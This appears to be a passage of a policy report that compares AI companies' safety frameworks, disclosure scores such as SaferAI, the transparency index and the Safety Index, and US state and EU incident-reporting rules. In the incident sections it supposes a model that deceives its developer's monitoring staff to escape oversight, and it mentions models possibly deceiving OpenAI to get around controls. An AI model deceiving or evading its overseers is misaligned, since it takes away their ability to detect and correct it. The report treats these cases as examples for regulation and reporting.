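Full disclosure also doesn't prevent a company from weakening its commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Meta had described its own retreat plainly in its changelog.

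People can only debate a change they have noticed, and a clear announcement can start that debate while they are still paying attention. In April 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model. By the next day, the changes had divided safety experts, and several of them praised the company for publishing the new framework, Fortune (2025) reported.

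The AI Office could begin without a new law, since it already has the documents it needs to calculate each signatory's rate and to ask a company about any change missing from its changelog. Researchers who score frameworks can help by stating which version they scored and scoring again after a revision. Otherwise, as Zhu points out, their score may apply to a promise the company no longer makes.

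## Comparing companies' disclosures from one year to the next

Few customers will read twelve companies' frameworks, and fewer will also read last year's versions. Many will instead look up a score from one of the several organisations that grade AI companies on their disclosures. These scores can change for reasons that have little to do with the company, so a higher score than last year's is not necessarily a sign of progress, though readers naturally take it as one.

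Scorers begin with a list of criteria, such as whether a framework defines the highest risk the company will accept. They mark each company's documents on every criterion and then combine the marks, often giving some criteria more weight than others. Two years' scores are hard to compare if, in the meantime:

- the scorers add, drop or tighten criteria
- they grade a different group of companies, which changes the average
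- a company publishes a new version of its framework
- other people do the scoring, or the same people become stricter
- a company moves information to a document that the scorers do not read

It is easy to overlook when a company moves material from one document to another. For example, someone who scores only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could mark the company down for leaving out goals and risk assessments that it now publishes in its Roadmap and Risk Reports.

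### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues has the most detailed scores. They marked twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a reason for each of the 780 marks.

A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 50 if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 if nothing is missing. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria form four groups of equal weight. Anthropic scored 26 per cent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governing the whole process, an average of 34.

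That was the highest overall score. OpenAI followed with 33 per cent, G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and NVIDIA 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 per cent.

A company that matched the best-scoring company on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that a company may find it easier to publish ambitious promises when it is under less pressure to carry them out. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, so G42's third place needs some caution.

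Nine of the twelve companies scored 0 on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk. A comparison that starts with the 2025 frameworks would not show that OpenAI had already dropped this workstream.

At least five of the scores now describe old texts.

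| Company | Overall score | Framework that SaferAI scored | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.2, May 2025 | 3.0, February 2026, and several since |
| Meta | 21% | 1.1, 2025 | 2, April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 2025 version | February 2026 |
| xAI | 16% | August 2025 | June 2026 |

Microsoft received 90 per cent for describing its governance, partly because it promised a review every six months. It has since changed the interval to twelve months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the study's figures are best treated as a record of 2025.

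SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, are not a good baseline either. They covered all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers, while the later study covers only frameworks. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope partly because companies that publish a lot had an advantage. This made comparisons between companies fairer, but the results are no longer comparable with the previous year's.

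### Two frameworks before and after a revision

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the old and new texts on the same criteria. The table lists the changes that lowered the companies' scores.

| Subject | Old text | New text | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **xAI, February to August 2025** | | | |
| Outside tests | Outside experts will test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks of safeguards and evaluations; external audit |
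| Discretion | "Would" for many commitments; xAI will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May" throughout; "we may notify" | Outside checks; external audit; escalation; information sharing |
| **Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0** | | | |
| Monitoring after release | Lists sources, such as misuse incidents and continued testing | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Safety cases | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
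| Thresholds | Two for cyberattacks, with numerical benchmarks; AI research compared with 2020–2024 | One for cyberattacks; AI research compared with "historical rates" | Definition of thresholds; risk tolerance |
| Competitors | No provision | A small increase in risk relative to competitors' models can help to justify a release | Risk tolerance |
| Governance | Names three councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |

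Some of these changes could have good explanations. Google DeepMind may have found that its two cyberattack thresholds measured nearly the same thing, or it may have wanted to avoid reaching the lower one. When a company gives no reason for a change, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it learned something or weakened its policy. Stelling and colleagues contrast these revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which came with extensive reasoning that readers could examine.

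The comparison shows the criteria on which the companies lost marks but not how many marks they lost, and it leaves out any improvements. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) helps a little with both gaps by providing SaferAI's earlier scores, from July 2025, for five companies on identifying risks.

| Company | July 2025 | Later study | New framework during the study |
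|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% | No |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% | No |
| Meta | 33% | 23% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% | Yes |
| xAI | 5% | 22% | Yes |

xAI's score for identifying risks rose by 17 points, so the revision that weakened its promise of outside testing probably improved another part of the framework. Google DeepMind gained five points, but so did OpenAI, apparently without changing a word. Meta lost ten. Stelling and colleagues mention new frameworks only from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the other three changes probably come from the scoring. Readers should therefore not make much of a difference of five or even ten points in one of the four groups.

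### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Academic researchers have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It covers companies' openness about training data, energy use and customers, among other topics, as well as safety. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the three editions so far.

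| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Indicators | Who prepared the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The original 100 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The same 100 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 7 companies themselves; the researchers for the other 6 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a decline in disclosure in 2025 after an improvement in 2024. Both changes probably happened, but the averages exaggerate their size.

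In 2023 the researchers searched for information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and the companies revealed new information in those reports on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public learned more, but much of the increase between the two years came from the change in method.

The average score fell 17 points in 2025, partly because the index covered a different group of companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index. They averaged 21.5 points, and without them the 2025 average would have been 49. Nine companies appear in both editions, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Among the eight whose scores or changes Wan and colleagues report exactly, the average fall was about six points, but results varied widely. IBM rose from 64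 to 95, while Mistral fell from 55 to 18.

Mistral's score fell for several reasons. The company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports prepared by the researchers score about half as much as companies' own. This is partly because the researchers can't find what a company has never published, and partly because companies that decline to write a report tend to be less open anyway. On six indicators that depend only on public material, the companies that declined averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the others. Mistral also changed its product, so the index scored a model with downloadable weights in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

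The indicators also became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had trained the model to have. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had warned that indicators might change if companies misunderstood them or if most companies already satisfied them. Such changes are sensible, because an index can't distinguish between companies that all get full marks. But they make it harder to tell whether companies become more or less transparent over time, which was one aim of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

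The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing what the same company disclosed about the same subject in different years, because these comparisons do not depend on which other companies are in the index or how the researchers define an average. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025.

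Six companies have appeared in all three editions. Their scores all rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, AI21 Labs gained 41 points, Amazon 27, Anthropic 10 and Google 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

Even published scores need checking. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's 2025 score as 43 in one place and 46 in another, and Meta's as 28 and 31. Only the higher figures produce the published average of 40.69.

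### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The experts used evidence on 37 indicators but decided for themselves how much each should count. The institute converted their grades to a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, averaged them for each area, and then averaged the areas.

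The table compares the results with those from a year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 (D-) |
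| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The average grade of the seven companies graded in both years rose from 1.40 to 1.47. The average for all graded companies fell from 1.40 to 1.27, but only because the two added companies had lower grades, so the fall does not mean that the industry got worse.

Letter grades can also mislead. The institute marks OpenAI as having declined because its grade fell from the C+ it had in the winter edition of December 2025. But its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+ and higher than it was the summer before. An average over six areas can also hide a change that matters a great deal to some readers. Anthropic's score hardly changed over the year in which it dropped its pause commitment, a step the institute urges it to reverse.

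The Future of Life Institute kept its method fairly stable between its winter *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the summer 2026 edition. It retained 35 indicators and most of the reviewers, and added one reviewer, one company (Mistral) and two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use. It also asked companies more detailed questions about their financial and other ties to outside evaluators, and gave reviewers a guide to new US state laws. The winter edition graded eight companies and placed Anthropic first in all six areas. In the summer edition, Anthropic led five areas and OpenAI led risk assessment.

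Adding even two indicators makes grades hard to compare from year to year when the weights aren't fixed. Both new indicators, incidents and military work, belong to the area that covers current harms, where OpenAI's grade fell from B to C between the two summers. Its record on the older indicators may have worsened, or the reviewers may have given a lot of weight to the new ones. Outsiders can't remove the new indicators and recalculate the grade, because the institute collects only one grade per area and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

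xAI's fall from D to F has a similar problem. The company returned the institute's survey for the previous edition but not for this one. Its practices may have deteriorated, but the reviewers also had less information about them.

The institute's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July. The index bases its grading of safety frameworks on SaferAI's criteria, although its own reviewers decide the grades. Agreement between the two projects about a framework is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated scorers would be.

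### Do the indexes reward paperwork?

A company can raise its score on the transparency index by writing more, without making its models any safer. IBM earned the highest score in the index's history with answers that nearly all followed the format of the researchers' examples. In 2025, companies could also respond to their draft scores, which added almost ten points on average.

SaferAI's method has the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could get a good mark for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

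The scorers have reasonable replies. Stelling and colleagues say they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means the risk management described in the framework is probably inadequate. A detailed promise may expose a company to legal liability, but they consider accountability the purpose of a framework. Wan and colleagues aim to measure disclosure itself, and their index has led companies to disclose more. Earlier research had found that, of 16 companies that promised the US government to protect their model weights, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time.

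The Future of Life Institute considers more evidence besides documents than the other two do. It includes safety benchmark results and a record of incidents, and for risk assessment it looks at tests companies have actually carried out.

These replies justify using the scores to compare documents, but not to decide which of two companies is safer when they score 34 and 33 per cent. The objection also becomes stronger with each edition, because companies learn what earns points. A low first score may reveal a real gap, but a later rise may not mean that the company has closed it.

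### A score that rises because the criteria changed

Suppose a campaign group scores the invented company that has the biology filter in 2025 and again in 2026. It uses six equally weighted criteria each year but replaces two of them in the second.

| Criterion | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear thresholds | 75 | 75 |
| Tests of safeguards | 50 | 50 |
| Account of changes | 50 | 25 |
| Named decision-makers | 25 | 25 |
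| Outside audit | 0 | Dropped |
| Search for unknown risks | 10 | Dropped |
| Channel for staff concerns | Not used | 75 |
| Incident plan | Not used | 50 |
| **Average** | **35** | **50** |

On the four criteria that the group used in both years, the company's score fell from 50 to 44, even though the group announces a 15-point improvement. The company did not improve on any of the four, and its account of changes became worse.

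This correction leaves out audits, incident plans and everything else that appears in only one year. To include them, the group can rescore each text on both full sets of criteria. Suppose it finds that the company already had the same staff channel and incident plan in 2025, and that it still has no outside audit and only a weak search for unknown risks.

| Criteria | 2025 text | 2026 text | Change |
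|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's own six | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| The four shared ones | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| All six from 2025 | 35 | 31 | −4 |
| All six from 2026 | 54 | 50 | −4 |

Every comparison that uses the same criteria for both years shows a small decline. The same 2025 text scores anywhere from 35 to 54, depending on the criteria. The group should therefore publish the criteria along with the change, and avoid comparing a 54 from one set of criteria with a 31 from another.

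### Rules for a fair repeat

Someone who wants to score the same companies again next year can avoid most of these problems with a few habits.

1. Record the version and date of every document, and keep a copy. If a company has both a voluntary framework and a legal one, state which one the score describes.
2. Score the old text again alongside the new one, with the same people and the same criteria. It helps to hide the dates from the scorers so that they do not expect progress or decline. They should also rescore at least one framework that has not changed. If its score moves by five points, a change of five points elsewhere means little.
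3. Publish the result on the shared criteria next to the result on the new ones. With fixed weights and a mark for each criterion, readers can do the calculation themselves.
4. Give a separate average for the companies that appear in both years.
5. When a commitment disappears from a framework, look for it in the company's other documents. If it is still there, record that it has moved and check whether the wording is as strong as before.
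6. Report missing data separately from low marks. "The company has no outside audit", "the company does not say whether it has one" and "the company did not return our survey" are different findings, and a zero for all three hides the difference.

The last rule can change a result considerably. If the campaign group had been unable to find out about the staff channel or the incident plan in 2026, the company would have scored 29 with zero for both and 63 with full marks for both. An accurate report would give a score of 44 on the four criteria with evidence and note that two are unknown, so the full score could be anywhere from 29 to 63.

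## Comparing disclosures across legal regimes

How much a company appears to disclose also depends on which law the document was written to comply with. A scorer who reads only a company's short California transparency report could mark the company down for omitting evidence that it gave the EU's AI Office in confidence. California and the EU already have duties in force, and New York and Illinois will join them on 1 January 2027.

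New York has substantially amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act since Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. She thought the Act's duties were broad but not specific enough, and agreed with legislators to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's law with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

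Comparisons from 2025 are therefore out of date. For example, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a New York bill that would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act has no such ban.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

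The table compares the four regimes. The columns for the two newer laws follow the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | Code published in July 2025 |
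| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California | At least 10²⁵ calculations, or designated by the AI Office |
| Developers with the full duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same | No revenue threshold |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | Same | Same | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
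| What the public receives | Framework and transparency reports | Same, plus a list of large developers | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
| What only officials receive | Incident reports and summaries on internal use | Same | Same | Full framework, full Model Reports and incident reports |
| Which officials | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; Attorney General for incidents | AI Office |
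| What the company may redact | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect | Same | Same | Public summaries: sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Model Reports for the AI Office: only what national security law requires |
| Report on a new model | By release | By release | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with the AI Office's consent |
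| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Same as New York | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### Which companies and models the laws cover

The three states count the calculations a developer uses to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (see the copy of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the invented company uses 9 × 10²⁵ calculations in the original training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so all three state laws cover the model. Without the reinforcement learning, only the EU's rules would cover it.

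The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers many more models. CSIS notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and around fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes that the state laws would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That seems too few, because Anthropic has published a framework specifically to comply with California's law. Epoch's figures are estimates, and outsiders often do not know how much computing power a company used.

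If a developer has published no framework, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is breaking the law or the law doesn't apply to it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

New York has a simpler solution. Large developers must file a statement with their business names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). A late draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same rule. A company could still fail to file, but journalists and customers could see that it was missing from the list and ask why.

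Whether a developer must publish a framework also depends on its revenue. A start-up that trains a very large model but earns $50 million a year does not have to publish one in any of the three states. It only has to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. The revenue threshold spares new companies much of the paperwork, although a developer's small size does not make its model safer. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

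The states' definition of a catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a framework written only for these laws need not discuss how the armed forces might use a model. It also excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form, unless the source is another AI model.

### What readers and officials can see

A customer in Berlin may learn more from the full framework a company publishes for California than from the summary it publishes under the EU Code. Officials may learn more under the EU Code, because only the AI Office receives full Model Reports.

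All three state laws include the same ten topics, but New York requires companies to say more about them. California and Illinois require a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. A general statement that the company uses outside experts where appropriate might be enough for California, but it is probably not detailed enough for New York.

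It is not yet clear how much detail New York will expect. Its Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so it could settle the question. California faces a similar question. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting such laws into practice, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

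Illinois adds two requirements that should help readers compare companies. Large developers must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so researchers will not have to copy test results out of long PDFs. They must also publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of each annual audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditors can see the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act.

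New York and Illinois have copied California's rules on redaction, including the duty to describe what a company removed and why. That duty can also help European readers, because the EU Code lets a company simply leave sensitive details out of a summary, but a company that publishes the same document for California has to describe its redactions.

In California, New York and Illinois, only officials see the regular summaries of the risk from a company's internal use of its models. In California, a company can set a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, while in New York and Illinois officials must agree to it. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law authorises officials to pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but doesn't list the summaries.

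Annual reports will give the public some information about incidents, but only anonymised totals and similar information. The reports are due from 1 January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep readers from guessing which company had the incident.

### When companies must report an incident

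The EU sets deadlines for reporting incidents by the type of harm. According to CSIS, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The states set one ordinary deadline for all critical safety incidents and a shorter one for emergencies. CSIS puts Illinois's ordinary deadline at 15 days, but the enacted law sets it at 72 hours.

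The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline, as the invented cases below show.

| What happens | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No report required | No report required | Five days, if the breach is serious |
| A model causes a serious power cut with $50 million of damage and no injuries | No report required | No report required | Two days |
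| A company loses control of a model, which causes one death | 15 days | 72 hours | Ten days |
| A model deceives the company to escape monitoring, outside a test for this, and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe | 15 days | 72 hours | No deadline unless it also causes one of the listed harms |

The first row shows a serious gap in the state laws. Under all three, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe, but officials would want to know about a theft before anyone is hurt. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. Removing the injury requirement would be a good place to start.

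OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. In the states, it would be reportable only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe, because no injuries have been publicly reported and the damage was probably far below $1 billion.

The deadlines also run from different moments. Suppose the invented company learns enough at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 to reasonably believe that its model has been deceiving the staff who monitor it, as in the last row of the table, and its engineers confirm this on 10 March. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from the reasonable belief, so both reports are due by 9 a.m. on 4 March.

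California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but the law does not define discovery. The report is due on 16 March if a reasonable belief counts as discovery, or on 25 March if discovery requires confirmation. New York's deadline could make this difference less important, since a company that has already written a report for New York gains little by withholding it from California for another two weeks.

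A report written after three days will contain less than one written after 15 days, and some of it may be wrong. All three states therefore let companies file an amended report later. In an emergency, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority need not be the state office that handles AI incidents, so that office may hear of the most urgent cases from someone else.

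### One company, two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a framework for legal compliance alongside their older voluntary one, so readers have two documents to check for each company, and the two may change at different times.

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July 2026 but not in its Frontier Compliance Framework until 24 July, so for 16 days the two documents set different thresholds for the same danger.

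| Date | Reader of the voluntary policy | Reader of the compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2026 | Can read the new threshold and compare it with the old one in a redline | Still sees the old threshold |
| 24 July 2026 | Learns nothing new | Can read the new threshold |
| 23 August 2026 | Has no legal deadline to rely on | Should have a published justification by now, if the change was material under SB 53 |
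| When Zhu collected the documents | Can still compare the old and new wording | Can read the current text and the changelog, but not the earlier texts |

The new threshold appeared in the voluntary policy on 8 July but not in the compliance framework until 24 July, so anyone who followed only the framework learned of it more than two weeks late. SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, so the old threshold remained the relevant one in California until the framework changed. Someone who read only the voluntary policy could easily have assumed that the new threshold already applied there.

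If a model had reached one threshold but not the other during those 16 days, Anthropic would have had to treat it differently under its two frameworks. There is no public evidence that this happened, and the company may have needed the time for legal review. It could have avoided the problem by giving both changes the same effective date.

If Anthropic also uses the compliance framework in Europe, the AI Office should have received the update within five business days of the company confirming it. The deadline would have been 31 July if Anthropic confirmed the update on the day it changed the text. California's officials had no right to receive the document directly and would have had to check the public website.

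The last row of the table shows the most lasting problem. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier versions of the compliance framework, so readers could see the company's description of each change but could not check it. They could look up the old threshold in the voluntary policy, but had to guess whether the compliance framework had used the same wording.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is complete for California but only a summary for Europe. If the document omits something, a Californian reader can conclude that the framework does not cover it, but a European reader cannot, because the AI Office may have a longer version that does. OpenAI could help both by marking where the longer version contains more.

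January 2027 will be a good time to compare the two companies' legal frameworks. If either company uses its current text in New York, that text will have to meet the state's requirement to describe the company's practices in detail. A much longer new version would suggest that the company had left out information it could have published for California, while an unchanged version would test how strictly New York interprets its law.

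### What counts as an equivalent rule

None of the three state laws lets a company comply by following another state's law or the EU Code. They recognise only federal rules, and to different extents.

California and New York accept federal rules in place of their own only for incident reporting. Officials may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A company can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks the state law. New York requires the company to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. California does not, so its officials might not learn of incidents that companies would otherwise have reported to them directly.

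Illinois goes further by allowing a company that follows a designated federal rule to count as complying with the whole Act, including the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports. The federal rule must have equivalent requirements for incident reports and independent audits, and must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act. These conditions do not expressly mention publication. If Illinois accepted a federal rule under which companies reported only to the government, the public could lose access to documents that the Act would otherwise make public.

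Under a different Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been protected from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules would have counted as meeting those publication requirements.

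Two sets of rules can be equally strict about safety but require very different public disclosures. The EU Code has developers send the full documents to the AI Office, so a developer could have gained the protection in Illinois without publishing a complete protocol anywhere. Any law that recognises another regime should require the company to publish at least as much as before and to send local officials a copy of whatever it gives the other regulator.

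No comprehensive federal law yet exists for the states to recognise. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would apply the three states' approach nationally, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's provisions on the most capable models closely track the state laws, but describes the draft's prospects as uncertain, partly because of the dispute over whether federal law should override state law. If federal law did override state law, the states' rules on equivalence would matter much less.

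### Should one document serve every regime?

A company can already use one framework for all three states because their laws list the same topics. It can also include each state's transparency report in its system card. This saves work and lets customers in different places rely on the same text. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers operate their models across the country. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that New York avoided adding to a patchwork of state laws by matching its rules to California's.

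A shared template does not necessarily prevent a state from asking for more, though the usual objection is that companies and legislators will settle on the least demanding content. CSIS writes that the measures with the widest support across regimes are the minimum that everyone could agree on. New York offers some evidence for this worry, because it dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models when it aligned its law with California's. Illinois, however, took the same template and added mandatory audits. OpenAI, which had opposed similar efforts before, endorsed the Illinois bill as a kind of "reverse federalism", according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

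The objection is only partly right about the company's own document, because a framework that serves several regimes has to satisfy the strictest one on every point. If the invented company writes a single public framework for California, New York and the EU, it must describe its practices in the detail New York requires, and it has good reason to cover manipulation, which only the EU's rules include. Californians would then receive more information than California law guarantees them.

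A company that uses a single legal framework has even more reason to be vague about promises that no law requires, such as a promise to have outsiders test the biology filter every three months, because a missed test could break the law in three states at once. Keeping such promises in a separate voluntary policy is a reasonable way to avoid this.

A company also cannot use the same document for the AI Office and the public, because the AI Office needs to see material that is unsafe to publish.

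It would therefore probably be best for companies to publish one framework for all the regimes, with short annexes for requirements specific to one regime, and to give the AI Office a fuller version. METR already marks which law each passage of its sample framework comes from, and companies could do the same. If a company's voluntary policy shares some of the framework's thresholds, the company should list them and change both documents on the same day.

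For Anthropic's threshold, the entry in such a list could be very short:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Threshold for automated research |
| Appears in | Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Same wording in both? | Yes, or an explanation of the difference |
| Effective date | One date for both documents |
| Earlier wording | Links to the previous version of each document |

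An entry like this would take a few minutes to write. With it, readers would have known on 8 July whether the legal threshold was also about to change, and Zhu could have checked the changelog against the old text.

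## Checking disclosures against what companies do

A company can publish a detailed framework that satisfies every regime and still not follow it. People who ask whether a company "keeps its safety promises" may mean whether its statements are true, whether it followed its own policy, or whether the policy reduced risk. The table applies these questions to the invented company with the biology filter.

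| Question | Example | Checks that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | "The filter stops 97 per cent of attempts." | Outsiders repeat the test, or an auditor reads the test records |
| Did the company follow its policy? | "We will test the filter within a week of any change to it." | Internal records, reports from staff, an audit, or a regulator's demand for documents |
| Did the policy reduce risk? | Fewer people get help with making a pathogen. | Attacks by independent testers, records of misuse and near misses, comparison with similar models that lack the filter |

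Checking whether a company followed its safety policy is different from checking whether its system is safe. The company might run every test on time and report the results accurately, but users could still get past the filter with a trick that no tester tried. It might also break the policy by running a test ten days late, without putting anyone in danger.

The effect on risk is the hardest to check because disasters are rare. If the filter cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of five years without one would be 95 per cent with the filter (0.99⁵) and 90 per cent without it (0.98⁵). Five years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the filter works.

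### The 2023 promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of companies' promises against public evidence. It scores all sixteen companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

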